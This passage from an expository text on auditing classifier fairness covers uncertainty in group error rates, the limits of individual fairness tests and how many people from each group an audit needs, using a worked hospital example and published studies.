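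To show that a gap is negligible, an auditor has to say how large a gap would matter and then rule out gaps that large. This is called equivalence testing, and *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* recommends it for results that researchers often summarise as "no effect". If the hospital would tolerate a gap of up to 5 points in either direction, an interval from −5 to 45 is far from showing that the classifier is acceptable, but it doesn't show that the classifier is unacceptable either. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) reports results that were inconclusive in the same way in a study of juvenile reoffending, even after dropping the smallest groups, and concludes that representation matters at least as much in test data as in training data.

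### Which rates suffer most

With the same 60 patients, chance affects the estimates of some rates more than others. Suppose that the classifier also flags 9 of the 45 healthy minority patients, an FPR of 20%, and that its FPR in the majority is also 20%. Precision is the share of flagged people who are ill, or 1 minus the false discovery rate. The selection rate is the share of the whole group that the classifier flags.

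| Measure | Who counts | Minority | Wilson 95% interval | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPR | Ill people | 9/15 = 60% | 36% to 80% | 80% |
| FPR | Healthy people | 9/45 = 20% | 11% to 34% | 20% |
| Precision | Flagged people | 9/18 = 50% | 29% to 71% | 57% |
| Selection rate | Everyone | 18/60 = 30% | 20% to 43% | 35% |

The intervals for the TPR and precision are nearly twice as wide as the other two. The selection rate's interval is no narrower than the FPR's, even though it is based on more people, because an estimated rate of 30% varies more than one of 20% at the same sample size.

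Which measure is hardest to estimate depends on the base rate. If only 5% of the minority were ill, the TPR would be based on 3 people and the FPR on 57. In lending, where most applicants repay, the FPR is usually harder to measure. The reliability of a precision estimate also depends on the classifier's cut-off, since a stricter cut-off flags fewer people.

Some rates can be undefined in very small groups. A random sample of ten people from a group with a 25% base rate has a 5.6% chance of containing no positives, which makes the TPR 0/0. Briscoe and colleagues show that the TPR, FPR and precision can all be undefined in this way, while accuracy and the selection rate cannot. Software that records 0/0 as 0% or 100% without warning would report an extreme gap with no evidence for it.

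The selection rate also has the advantage of needing no labels. Statistical parity compares selection rates, so the hospital could run the classifier on many more minority patients without finding out which of them are ill. Testing 600 minority patients instead of 60 would reduce the margin of error for the gap in selection rates from 12 points to 4.

*Are fairness metric scores enough to assess discrimination biases in machine learning?* (2023) recommends comparing selection rates when datasets are small. Its experiments predicted people's occupations, and the smallest sample produced only 41 predicted surgeons in the test set, compared with 903 for the largest. In small samples, the gaps between men and women were unstable, and the gaps in true positive rate (TPR) and selection rate sometimes changed direction. Overall, the selection rate gap still appeared steadier than the other measures.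 *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024) gives the same advice and attributes the result to the number of people each measure counts. But the training data shrank along with the test data in these experiments, so some of the instability may have come from differences between the classifiers.

A steadier measure is not necessarily better at detecting a problem. When two groups have the same base rate,

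gap in selection rates = base rate × TPR gap + (1 − base rate) × FPR gap

In the hospital, the gap in selection rates is 0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × 0 = 5 points. Comparing selection rates instead of TPRs roughly halves the margin of error, from 25 points to 12, but it cuts the gap to a quarter, from 20 points to 5. The gap is then only 0.8 standard errors from zero, compared with 1.6 for the TPR gap. With these 60 patients, the hospital is therefore less likely to notice the problem if it switches to statistical parity.

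The two terms can also cancel out. If the classifier flagged 12 healthy minority patients instead of 9, it would flag 21 of the 60, or 35%, the same rate as in the majority. Statistical parity would then hold, and no amount of unlabelled data would show that the classifier misses 40% of ill minority patients but only 20% of ill majority patients.

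## When is an individual fairness test more dependable?

In the hospital from the last section, the TPR for minority patients depended on only the 15 who were ill. An individual fairness test can use all 60 minority patients. It compares the predictions for similar people, so in its basic form it needs no record of who was ill and no group averages. In some versions, an auditor copies each record, changes the ethnicity and runs the classifier on both versions, which gives 3,060 pairs from the hospital's 60 minority and 3,000 majority patients.

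This can make the result more precise. If changing the ethnicity alters none of the 60 minority patients' predictions, the 95% upper limit on the share of predictions it would alter for minority patients in general is about 5%. By comparison, if the classifier misses none of the 15 ill patients, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate is 18%.

Individual tests can also detect problems that group averages hide. A survey by Makhlouf and colleagues gives a hypothetical hiring example with five women and five men in which the TPR (1/2), FPR (2/3), precision (1/3) and accuracy (2/5) are the same for both sexes. The classifier rejects a qualified woman with education level 12 and eight years of experience, but it accepts a man with level 11 and the same experience. It also accepts two unqualified women with level 8 and two years of experience. By the survey's distance measure, the rejected woman and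 the accepted man are only 0.08 apart, while their predictions differ by 1. This pair shows that the classifier is inconsistent, but not that it rejected the woman because of her sex.

### Changing only the protected attribute

The attribute-flip test checks more directly whether the protected attribute makes a difference:

1. Take each record in the test data.
2. Make a copy that differs only in the protected attribute.
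3. Run the classifier on both versions.
4. Report how many predictions change, and in which direction.

The auditor usually has to generate the copies because few real people match on everything else. The result for any one person is exact if the classifier always gives the same output for the same input. Sampling error matters only when the auditor generalises to people outside the test data.

In *Auditing ML Models for Individual Bias and Unfairness*, Xue, Yurochkin and Sun (2020) developed a statistical version of the flip test and applied it to COMPAS, the data set on reoffending. Their statistic, FaiTH, is the largest increase in a classifier's error that an auditor can cause by replacing people with similar people who have the same true label. For COMPAS, they counted two people as similar only if they were identical except for race or gender. With that definition, FaiTH is the share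 of people whose correct predictions would become wrong after such a change. Unlike the basic flip test, it needs true labels.

With an ordinary logistic regression, the error rate would rise by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 5 to 7). Xue and colleagues had set a tolerance of 3.65 points, based on estimates of how many US prisoners are innocent, so the model failed. They then tried several methods for reducing gaps between groups. Giving some training examples more weight cut the average of the TPR and FPR gaps from 23 points to 2, but FaiTH rose from 6 points to 15 because the new model relied heavily on race. A logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients passed the test with a FaiTH of 2 points, yet its average gap was still 19 points. A model's result on an individual test is therefore weak evidence about the size of its error-rate gaps, and vice versa.

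The flip test cannot detect proxies, which are features that carry information about the protected attribute. A classifier that does not take the protected attribute as an input always passes, even if it relies on proxies. For example, an employer's classifier might ignore race but penalise applicants from certain neighbourhoods. If the auditor changes an applicant's race but not their address, the prediction stays the same.

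Changing one field can also create an implausible person. For example, changing only the sex of the wives in the Adult income data produces male wives, a combination that almost never occurs in that data set. A chest X-ray has no single field to change. Counterfactual fairness is meant to solve this problem by also changing whatever the protected attribute would have affected, but Makhlouf and colleagues point out that this requires a full causal model of how the features arise.

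### A flip test on the single cut-off

In the earlier blood-protein example, the classifier applies the majority's cut-off of 0.5 to everyone, although the disease starts at 0.7 in the minority. It does not use group membership, so the flip test finds no violations however many people the auditor tests. The table compares this classifier with one that uses the right cut-off for each group.

| | One cut-off of 0.5 | Cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.7 |
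|---|---|---|
| Majority FPR | 0% | 0% |
| Minority FPR | 28.6% | 0% |
| Predictions that change when the group changes | 0% | 20% |

The flip test passes the classifier that makes mistakes and fails the one that makes none. This is a serious problem for the claim being tested, because a shortage of minority training data can lead a classifier to apply the majority's rule to everyone.

A defender of individual fairness can reply that the flip test uses the wrong similarity metric. It treats two people with a level of 0.6 as alike, even though one is ill and the other is healthy. A better metric would compare how far each person is from their own group's threshold:

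d(i, j) = |(x_i − t_i) − (x_j − t_j)|

Here x is the protein level, and t is 0.5 for the majority and 0.7 for the minority. A minority member at 0.6 and a majority member at 0.4 are both 0.1 below their thresholds, so the distance between them is zero. The classifier labels the minority member ill and the majority member healthy, which violates individual fairness. Every minority member between 0.5 and 0.7 has a counterpart like this, so the test would find everyone the classifier mislabels.

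But this metric uses the threshold of 0.7, which the classifier failed to learn. Buyl and De Bie (2022), in *Inherent Limitations of AI Fairness*, argue more generally that anyone with an unbiased test of similarity could use it to build an unbiased classifier, so the test is as hard to develop as the classifier. An auditor could estimate the threshold from labelled minority patients, but could use the same patients to estimate the FPR directly.

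The objection is weaker if the knowledge comes from elsewhere. A clinical study might already have established that the disease starts at 0.7 in the minority, and the developer might have overlooked it. The auditor could then find the problem without any labelled minority patients. An individual fairness test is therefore more dependable when its metric doesn't depend on the same scarce data as the classifier.

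### Comparing people who are similar but not identical

The inequality from Dwork and colleagues applies to every pair of people. The hospital has 60 × 3,000 = 180,000 pairs of one minority and one majority patient, but every pair includes one of the same 60 minority patients. A different sample of 60 could change all the comparisons at once, so the number of pairs greatly overstates the amount of evidence.

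Many audits compare each person only with their nearest neighbours. *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) uses a measure based on consistency:

inconsistency = average over everyone of |own prediction − average prediction of the k nearest neighbours|

With k = 5, if the classifier accepts someone but rejects four of their five neighbours, that person adds |1 − 0.2| = 0.8 to the average. The measure needs no labels. However, the paper cites Waller and colleagues' (2025) concern that averaging can hide unfairness to individuals and that the result is sensitive to the metric.

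The measure also cannot detect mistakes that the classifier makes consistently. In the protein example, the neighbours of a healthy minority member at 0.6 all have levels close to 0.6, and the classifier labels them all ill, so the inconsistency there is zero. If the metric uses the same features as the classifier, people at distance zero must get the same prediction. As the data become denser, neighbours become almost identical and the inconsistency shrinks towards zero, whatever the error rates. The metric is informative only if it ignores some features that the classifier uses, such as proxies, or includes relevant facts that the classifier lacks.

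Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, describe a test that does not need real neighbours. For each person in the test data, an algorithm changes the features in small steps that increase the classifier's loss, a measure of how wrong its prediction is. A penalty discourages changes that the metric counts as important, so the algorithm mostly changes features that should not matter. The auditor divides the new loss by the original loss and averages this ratio over everyone. Maity and colleagues suggest a tolerance of 1.25, adapted from the four-fifths rule in US employment law. The classifier fails if the lower end of a one-sided 95% confidence interval is above 1.25.

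Researchers tried the test on 400 simulated people, about 10% of whom belonged to a minority. The groups differed mainly in one feature, which the correct metric ignored. The researchers applied the test to logistic regressions with many combinations of coefficients. The statistic rose as a model relied more on the feature that the metric ignored, but it did not change with the model's reliance on the legitimate feature. So the test can work with only about 40 minority members. But the researchers knew the correct metric because they had designed the data, and they did not check whether group measures would have done worse.

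When they made the metric slightly wrong, by rotating the direction it ignored by 5 or 10 degrees, the test began to reject models that relied heavily on the legitimate feature. Their theory implies that the metric's error must shrink faster than 1/n, where n is the number of people in the audit, to be negligible beside the sampling error. This is hard to achieve if the metric comes from a small group's data. The test also requires true labels and the model's gradients, which measure how its output responds to small changes in each feature. Outside auditors rarely have access to these gradients.

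Tests of this kind can also overlook a small group because they detect violations only in aggregate, as *Training individually fair ML models with Sensitive Subspace Robustness* (2019) notes of a closely related audit. Suppose a classifier treats all 60 minority patients inconsistently, but none of the other 3,000. FaiTH could then be at most 60/3,060, or about 2 percentage points, which is below the tolerance that Xue and colleagues used for COMPAS. An auditor concerned about the minority would need to compute the statistic for its members separately, and the result would then depend on only 60 people.

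### Opposite results from two individual tests

Joshi (2025), in *Detecting Statistically Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms*, ran a flip test and a matching test on predictions of reoffending, using data from the US National Institute of Justice. Joshi gives the size of the dataset as 250,000, but the results tables cover about 25,750 people. The flip test changed each person's recorded race. The matching test paired each person with the most similar person of the other race, using the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for the spread of the features and the correlations between them.

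The table shows the results for one of the four models, a linear discriminant analysis. A "better" prediction means that the model predicts no reoffending.

| | White people (10,949) | Black people (14,801) |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction gets better when race changes | 265 | 0 |
| Prediction gets worse when race changes | 0 | 354 |
| Match of the other race has a better prediction | 2,337 | 3,723 |
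| Match of the other race has a worse prediction | 3,005 | 3,366 |
| Match has the same prediction | 5,607 (51%) | 7,712 (52%) |

The model favours Black people according to the flip test but white people according to the matching test. Both results could be right, because the flip test isolates the effect of the race field, while the matching test also includes the effects of any remaining differences between the matched people. Those differences may be proxies for race or legitimate reasons for different predictions, and the matching test does not distinguish between the two.

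The matches were also poor. Pairing people at random would give both people the same prediction about 54% of the time with this model, slightly more often than the matching did. The "most similar" people were evidently not similar in the respects that affected the classifier's predictions, even though both groups had more than 10,000 members. Joshi concludes that all four models were biased against Black people in the matching test, but with logistic regression, Black people received better predictions than their white matches more often than the reverse (3,175 against 2,727).

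Joshi tested for significance with McNemar's test, which checks whether changes in the two directions are equally common, so individual violations can cancel out. With a random forest, changing the race altered 681 predictions, about 2.6% of the total, but the changes were fairly balanced and the result was not significant. The attribute-flip requirement allows no changes, so each of those 681 is a violation. The matching test also treats its pairs as independent, although 14,801 Black people cannot each have a different match among 10,949 white people. Its p-values are therefore probably too small.

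### How scarcity affects neighbours

Members of a smaller group are further apart. If n people are spread evenly over d features, the number within a small distance r of someone is proportional to n × r^d, so the typical distance to the nearest neighbour is proportional to n^(−1/d). The table gives the side of a box that contains one person on average, when each feature runs from 0 to 1.

| Number of features | 10,000 people | 100 people | How much larger with 100 people |
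|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 100 times |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 10 times |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |
| 20 | 0.63 | 0.79 | 1.3 times |

With five features, neighbours in a group with one-hundredth as many people are about 2.5 times as far away. The ratio is smaller with 20 features, but only because even the larger group's neighbours are far apart. A box with sides of 0.63 covers most of each feature's range, so the people in it may have little in common.

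An individual fairness test produces false alarms when it compares people with distant neighbours. Suppose both groups need the same cut-off of 0.5 on a single feature, and the classifier applies it correctly. If an auditor compares each majority member with the closest of ten minority members, about 4.5% of the pairs will have different predictions. With 1,000 minority members, the same classifier will give different predictions for only about 0.05% of the pairs.

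It helps to start matching from the smaller group, because each minority member usually has a close match among thousands of majority members, as long as the two groups' features overlap. The hospital would then have 60 reasonably good pairs. If the predictions differed in 12 of them, the 95% Wilson interval for the share of differing pairs would run from 12% to 32%, which is narrower than the interval for the TPR but still wide.

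Some measures instead make isolated people seem better treated than they are. Zhao and Ng (2026), in *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency*, compare each person's prediction with a weighted average for everyone within a chosen radius, including that person. Someone with nobody else in the radius therefore gets an unfairness score of zero. The formula also implies that, if predictions are between 0 and 1, a person with one neighbour can score at most 0.5 and a person with nine at most 0.9. A larger radius finds more neighbours but may include people who are not comparable. Zhao and Ng therefore report how many people have at least one neighbour, and give separate results for them. An auditor studying a scarce group needs that count for the group itself, because a high overall figure may mostly describe the majority.

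### Stable neighbours may not be similar

Small inaccuracies in the data can also change who counts as a neighbour. Binita Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, works out when this matters (the lead author of the 2021 paper is Subha Maity). The theory keeps the classifier's predictions fixed and lets each person's features move by a distance of at most ε, perhaps because of rounding or measurement noise. The separation margin is the gap between a person's furthest neighbour and the closest person who is not a neighbour:

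margin = distance to the closest non-neighbour − distance to the furthest neighbour

If each person moves by at most ε, the distance between any two people changes by at most 2ε. Someone's furthest neighbour could therefore end up 2ε further away and their closest non-neighbour 2ε closer, which shrinks the margin between those two distances by at most 4ε. If the margin is larger than 4ε, the person's neighbours stay the same, and so does their fairness score. For example, if someone's tenth neighbour is 0.30 away and the eleventh-closest person is 0.34 away, movements of less than 0.01 cannot change their ten neighbours.

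If some neighbours do change, the theory limits the effect. For a score that averages over k neighbours,

change in score ≤ (M/k) × (number of neighbours who leave + number who join)

where M is the largest size of the score for one pair. With ten neighbours and M = 1, replacing one neighbour changes the result by at most 0.2. The true limit is 0.1 if the pair scores are between 0 and 1, as they are for consistency.

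Maity tested the theory on Adult, COMPAS and a bank marketing data set, using logistic regression, ten neighbours and 30 random sets of small feature changes. The results stayed within the predicted limits. Neighbours changed more often in COMPAS, where the margins were smaller, and people with larger margins had more stable scores. The median over neighbours was more stable than the score of the worst neighbour alone.

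None of this shows that the neighbours are truly similar, since the theorem would apply equally well to a metric based on an irrelevant trait such as shoe size. Scarcity can make a person's list of neighbours more stable while making the neighbours less similar. If a group's members become 2.5 times as far apart, the gap between the tenth and eleventh neighbours also becomes about 2.5 times as large, so the same amount of noise is less likely to change the list. An auditor could then get almost the same score after every small change to the data, even though the score is based on comparisons between people who have little in common.

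The theory also does not cover the effect of drawing a different sample of people. Zhao and Ng point out that a new reference population can change a person's score even if their prediction stays the same. For a group with few members in the data, this may matter more than noise in the features. The experiments did not vary group size, so they cannot show how much it affects either kind of stability.

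### Where similarity metrics come from

Dwork and colleagues expected experts to supply a metric for each task. Lahoti, Gummadi and Weikum (2019), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness with Pairwise Fair Representations*, argue that people find it very hard to quantify how similar two individuals are. They suggest asking which individuals are equally deserving, or grouping candidates into classes on that basis. A recruiter might judge a programming languages researcher to be as strong as a machine learning researcher with more citations, because citation counts are lower in programming languages. These judgements need to cover only a sample of the training data, which makes the method more practical when a group is small.

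When judges may struggle to compare people from different groups, or may be prejudiced when they do, Lahoti and colleagues suggest ranking each group separately and linking people at the same rank, such as the top 10% of women with the top 10% of men. This avoids direct comparisons between groups, but it assumes people at equal ranks are equally deserving. In the protein example, it would link a minority member at 0.6 with a majority member at 0.6, because protein levels are distributed the same way in both groups, although only the majority member is ill. An auditor using these links would approve the single cut-off and fault the classifier that makes no mistakes, as with the flip test. Ranks are also unreliable in small samples. In a sample of ten people, the top 10% is one person, who may be well below the top 10% of the whole group.

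A third approach is to learn the metric from data. For Adult, Maity and colleagues trained models to predict race and gender from the other features, and then ignored the combinations of features that these models relied on. This can deal with some proxies that the flip test misses. A method for enforcing equalized odds reduced the average of the TPR and FPR gaps between men and women from 15 points to almost zero. With the learned metric, however, the lower confidence limit for the average loss ratio, which the individual test compares with 1.25, rose from 3.7 to 5.7. The approach has the drawback of treating every feature that predicts the group as suspect, including legitimate ones. It also does not help in the protein example, because protein levels do not predict group membership and so there is nothing to ignore.

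These metrics all depend on accurate features, so Makhlouf and colleagues recommend individual tests only when measurement bias is unlikely. They describe a US health care algorithm that used patients' past medical costs. Black patients had spent less on care than white patients, so they were sicker at the same predicted score. If a metric treats equal costs as equal needs, it counts a Black patient and a healthier white patient as similar. The algorithm passes by giving them the same score, even though the Black patient needs more help. Collecting more records of the same kind would give that patient closer matches on cost but would not fix the comparison.

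The basic flip test and the consistency measure ignore the labels in the test data, so mislabelled test cases cannot distort them. This is an advantage over the TPR and FPR, but the tests by Xue and colleagues and by Maity and colleagues lack it because they use labels to decide when a prediction is wrong.

### Is individual fairness more fundamental?

Some people might prefer individual tests for a moral reason, even if the tests are hard to carry out. If fairness simply means treating similar people similarly, group measures are at best a rough substitute. Two philosophical papers argue against giving individual fairness this moral priority.

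Binns (2020), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, argues that the two kinds of measure do not express conflicting principles, because the same moral view can support both. Someone who believes that differences in test scores between groups come from unequal opportunities and should not affect university admissions could require equal admission rates or adjust the similarity metric. In an example of such an adjustment from Lahoti and colleagues, an expert treats a Black student as equally deserving as a white student with a slightly higher score, partly because retaking the test costs money. Someone who thinks the scores measure merit accurately would reject both changes. Choosing individual fairness does not settle this disagreement about what the scores mean.

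Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, argues that individual fairness cannot be the definition of fairness. A decision-maker can treat similar people similarly and still treat them all unfairly. The similarity metric also requires moral judgements about which differences matter, so it cannot be their source. Metrics learned from people's opinions may reproduce their biases, and some values may be impossible to combine on a single scale. Fleisher concludes that individual fairness is one useful tool among several.

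The hospital example illustrates Fleisher's first objection. A classifier that declared every patient healthy would satisfy the Dwork inequality under any metric but miss everyone who was ill. Its TPR would be zero in both groups, so comparing the groups would not reveal the problem either. But an auditor who computed the TPRs would see that they were zero, whereas the inequality does not involve the true labels.

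### When the claim holds

The survey's claim is most convincing when the auditor wants to know whether a classifier uses the protected attribute directly. The auditor can run the flip test on every available record, and a shortage of labelled minority cases does not matter. But the auditor must be able to query the classifier, and the altered records must be realistic.

A comparison of similar people can also be more dependable than an error-rate gap, but it needs much more to go right:

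- The metric comes from reliable knowledge outside the scarce data, such as a clinical study.
- The recorded features are equally accurate for both groups, and the metric allows for any difference in what they mean.
- Each minority member has close matches in the majority.
- The auditor reports the minority's results separately, including how many of its members had no good match.

The claim fails if the minority needs a different rule that nobody has discovered, because the metric will probably contain the same mistake as the classifier. It also fails if the features are less accurate for the minority, or if its members have no real counterparts in the majority. An individual test also cannot replace an error rate when the auditor needs to know the error rate. The hospital still has to test its classifier on minority patients known to be ill to find out how many of them it misses.

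## How many people from each group does an audit need?

With 15 ill minority patients, the hospital in the earlier example had only a 39% chance of detecting that its classifier missed ill minority patients at twice the majority's rate. It could have calculated this chance before testing anyone, and tested more minority patients.

### Four choices to make first

1. **The error rate.** This choice determines who counts, which for the TPR is only the people whose true label is positive ("positives" for short).
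2. **The smallest gap worth detecting.** The hospital might decide that it would reject a classifier whose TPR was 10 points lower for the minority.
3. **The false alarm rate.** This is the chance of declaring a gap when the groups are truly equal, usually set at 5%.
4. **The power.** This is the chance of detecting a gap of the chosen size if it exists, usually set at 80%. Even a well-planned audit will therefore miss one in five such gaps.

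An audit's power to detect a gap depends heavily on group size. In an experiment in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit*, the same 15-point gap was detected in about 9% of runs when the group had 5 people and 95% when it had 120.

### The basic calculation

If both groups have the same number of positives, n, the requirement is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / gap²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two TPRs. A gap counts as significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true gap is another 0.84 standard errors beyond that, about 80% of samples will give a significant result.

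To detect a difference between true positive rates of 70% and 80%, an audit needs 7.85 × (0.21 + 0.16)/0.01 ≈ 290 actual positives per group. If the base rate is 10%, the auditor has to label about 2,900 people per group to find that many positives.

| Majority TPR vs minority TPR | Positives per group | Labelled people per group at a 10% base rate | Minority positives if the majority's TPR is already known |
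|---|---|---|---|
| 80% vs 60% | 79 | 790 | 47 |
| 80% vs 70% | 290 | 2,900 | 165 |
| 80% vs 75% | 1,090 | 10,900 | 590 |
| 80% vs 77.5% | 4,200 | 42,000 | 2,190 |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of people, because the formula divides by the gap squared.

The last column applies when there are so many majority positives that their TPR is known almost exactly. The hospital, with 750 ill majority patients, is close to this case. To detect a 20-point gap, it would need about 49 ill minority patients. At its base rate of 25%, that means testing about 200 minority patients, but it tested 60.

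An auditor who can't choose the sample size can use the same calculation to find the smallest gap that the audit would detect with 80% power. With 15 ill minority patients, that gap is about 36 points, so the audit would reach 80% power only if the classifier's true TPR for the minority were 44% or lower.

An audit also needs more people from each group when it compares more groups. An auditor who compares five minority groups with the majority might allow a 1% false alarm rate for each comparison, to keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% or less. Detecting a difference between 70% and 80% would then take about 430 positives per group instead of 290.

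### Unequal groups and tolerances

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a more general formula, which allows for unequal groups and for a tolerance, the largest gap that the auditor would accept:

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁²/s₁ + σ₂²/s₂) / (gap − tolerance)²

- N is the total number of people in both groups.
- s₁ and s₂ are the groups' shares of the sample.
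- σ² measures how much one person's result varies. For a selection rate r, it is r(1 − r). For the TPR, it is TPR × (1 − TPR) / base rate, because only some of the people sampled are positives. For the FPR, it is FPR × (1 − FPR) / (1 − base rate).

The total sample is smallest when each group's share is proportional to its σ. In the example with TPRs of 80% and 70% and a base rate of 10% in both groups, the best split is 47% majority and 53% minority, which requires only about 25 fewer people than the 5,800 needed with equal groups. The split matters more when base rates differ. If the base rate were 20% in the majority and 5% in the minority, about 70% of the sample should come from the minority, and the total would be 13% smaller than with equal groups.

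Showing that a true gap of 10 points exceeds a tolerance of 5 takes four times as many people as showing that it exceeds zero. Singh and colleagues suggest testing against a tolerance for outside auditors, who want to show that a model is unfair. A company that wants to show that its own model is fair needs an equivalence test instead. If the TPR is truly 80% in both groups, the company would need about 1,100 positives per group for an 80% chance of ruling out gaps of more than 5 points.

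Their worked examples use a model that predicts from census survey data whether someone earns over $50,000. Its TPR is 79% for white people and 68% for Black people. The totals below assume the best split of the sample between the two groups.

| Measure | Gap | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 9 points | 855 |
| TPR | 11 points | 1,379 |
| Precision | 6 points | 4,364 |
| FPR | 3 points | 6,540 |
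| Share of negative predictions that are right | 0.3 points | 846,671 |

The last figure is so large because it is based on the gap already measured in the data, which is only 0.3 points. Few auditors would care about a gap that small, so it is better to plan the audit around the smallest gap that matters. The totals are also slightly high, because Singh and colleagues look for a gap in only one direction but use 1.96, the critical value for a two-sided test. A one-sided test at 5% would need about a fifth fewer people.

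To use any of these formulas, the auditor needs rough values for the error rates and base rates. Singh and colleagues suggest taking them from an earlier audit, the training data or a small pilot study. Using a pilot to set the group sizes can bias the final estimate, but they say the auditor can avoid this by pooling the pilot and main results.

### Why the test data should not mirror the population

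Most people in a random sample of the population belong to the majority group. For example, *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* calculates that a random sample of 511 patients from one hospital dataset would include about 370 White, 40 Black, 18 Hispanic and 13 Asian patients.

If the minority is 10% of the population and the base rate is 10% in both groups, a random sample would need about 17,900 labelled people to detect the difference between a TPR of 70% in one group and 80% in the other. A sample with equal groups would need 5,800. In the census example, where Black people are 7% of the data, detecting the gap in selection rates would take about 3,200 people with a random sample and 855 with equal groups.

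A sample that mirrors the population is better suited to estimating one figure for everyone. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) shows, for one such type of estimate, that sampling groups at their population shares is optimal only if results vary equally within every group. This condition is often roughly met, but meeting it does not help in comparing the groups.

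The usual solution is to sample each group separately and oversample the small ones. The people chosen must still be a random sample of their group. Recruiting extra minority patients from a specialist clinic would bring back the earlier problem of testing the classifier mainly on severe cases.

Each group's own error rates then need no correction, but figures for the whole population need weighting. Each person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If the minority is 10% of the population and half of the sample, its members get a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 and majority members get 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. If accuracy is 70% for the minority and 90% for the majority, the unweighted average is 80%, but the correct figure is 88%. Oversampling also makes the overall figure less precise. The sample of 5,800 people in equal groups would estimate it about as precisely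 as a random sample of 3,500.

### Using predictions to choose whom to label

Running the classifier usually takes little time or money, but checking whether its prediction is correct may require a biopsy or a specialist. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* reports that labelling a hospital discharge summary can take up to ten minutes, so labelling 5,800 could take nearly 1,000 hours. Auditors may therefore be tempted to label mainly the people whom the classifier flags, since many of the positives are among them.

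Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, show how badly this can go wrong. In their hypothetical cancer screening programme, a scan flags 100 of 500 patients. Doctors biopsy 75 of the flagged patients and find 50 cancers, but they biopsy only 40 of the other 400 and find 5. Among the biopsied patients, the scan's TPR is 50/55 = 91%. The correction scales each set of results up to the number of patients it represents:

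cancers among flagged patients ≈ 100 × 50/75 = 67

cancers among unflagged patients ≈ 400 × 5/40 = 50

corrected TPR = 67/(67 + 50) = 57%

An auditor has to make this correction separately for each group. Suppose the scan worked equally well in a second group, but doctors there biopsied 200 of the 400 unflagged patients and found 25 cancers. The second group's uncorrected TPR would be 50/75 = 67%, which would create a false gap of 24 points between the groups.

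The corrected figure can also be very unstable. Each cancer found among the 40 unflagged patients stands for ten in the full group, so finding one instead of two would raise the corrected TPR from 77% to 87%. The problem is worse when misses are rare. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) considers a platform where about one in 1,000 of the posts left up breaks the rules. Estimating that rate with a standard error equal to 20% of the rate would take about 25,000 labelled posts.

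Labelling a larger share of the flagged people may not make the estimate more precise. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 minority patients are ill, and the classifier flags 160 patients, including 70 of the ill ones. The other 30 are among the 840 it doesn't flag. If the auditor labels equal numbers of flagged and unflagged patients, the corrected TPR is less precise than with the same number of labels chosen at random, because most of the uncertainty is about how many ill patients the classifier missed. The corrected TPR is most precise when about 18% of the labels come from flagged patients, which is only slightly more than their 16% share of the group.

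Scores are more useful than yes-or-no predictions. If 24 of the 30 missed patients were among the 140 with scores just below the cut-off, the auditor could label more of those 140 and get the same precision with about 47% fewer labels than random sampling. But this requires a good guess about where the missed patients are. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling*, Marsigli and Lopez de Haro (2026) note that finding the ideal split would take many labels. They divide the data into rough categories, sample by score within each and weight every case by the inverse of its chance of selection. This was about nine times as efficient as random sampling with 100 labels on a set of handwritten digits, but only 1.4 times as efficient with 500 labels on credit defaults. They estimated overall error rates, so the savings for a gap between groups could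 differ.

Another option is to label people at random and use the unlabelled records in the analysis too. *Reliable fairness auditing with semi-supervised inference* uses the labelled members of each group to estimate every unlabelled member's chance of being positive, based on the score and other recorded facts. In an audit of a depression classifier with 872 labelled and 28,766 unlabelled patients, getting the same precision without the unlabelled records would have taken about 1.8 times as many labels. The method still works if the auditor oversamples a group, but its confidence intervals were too narrow in a simulation where the smallest group had about 40 labelled people.

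A language model can also produce cheap labels, but its mistakes can make the measured TPR differ between groups when the true TPR is the same. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) points out that negatives wrongly labelled as positive can outnumber real positives when positives are rare. Suppose a classifier has a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 10% in two groups, and a language model recognises every positive but also labels 5% of negatives as positive. If the language model's mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's, the measured TPR will be 51% in a group with a base rate of 10% and 41% in a group with a base rate of 5%. The auditor therefore needs expert labels for a random sample from each group to estimate the language model's error rates.

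### Stopping early

An auditor who doesn't know how large the gap is may want to collect data gradually and stop once the answer is clear. Repeating an ordinary test as the data come in isn't valid, because each test adds another chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced tests at the 5% level raise the total false alarm rate to about 14%.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, offer a test that allows the auditor to stop at any time. The auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and bets on each new pair of positives, one from each group. To look for a lower TPR in the minority, the auditor could stake a fraction λ of the money each time:

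- If the classifier catches the majority member and misses the minority member, the money is multiplied by 1 + λ.
- If it does the reverse, the money is multiplied by 1 − λ.
- If it treats both the same, the money doesn't change.

If the TPRs are equal, the bets are fair, and the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is at most 1 in 20. The auditor can therefore declare a gap as soon as the money reaches $20, with a false alarm rate of at most 5%.

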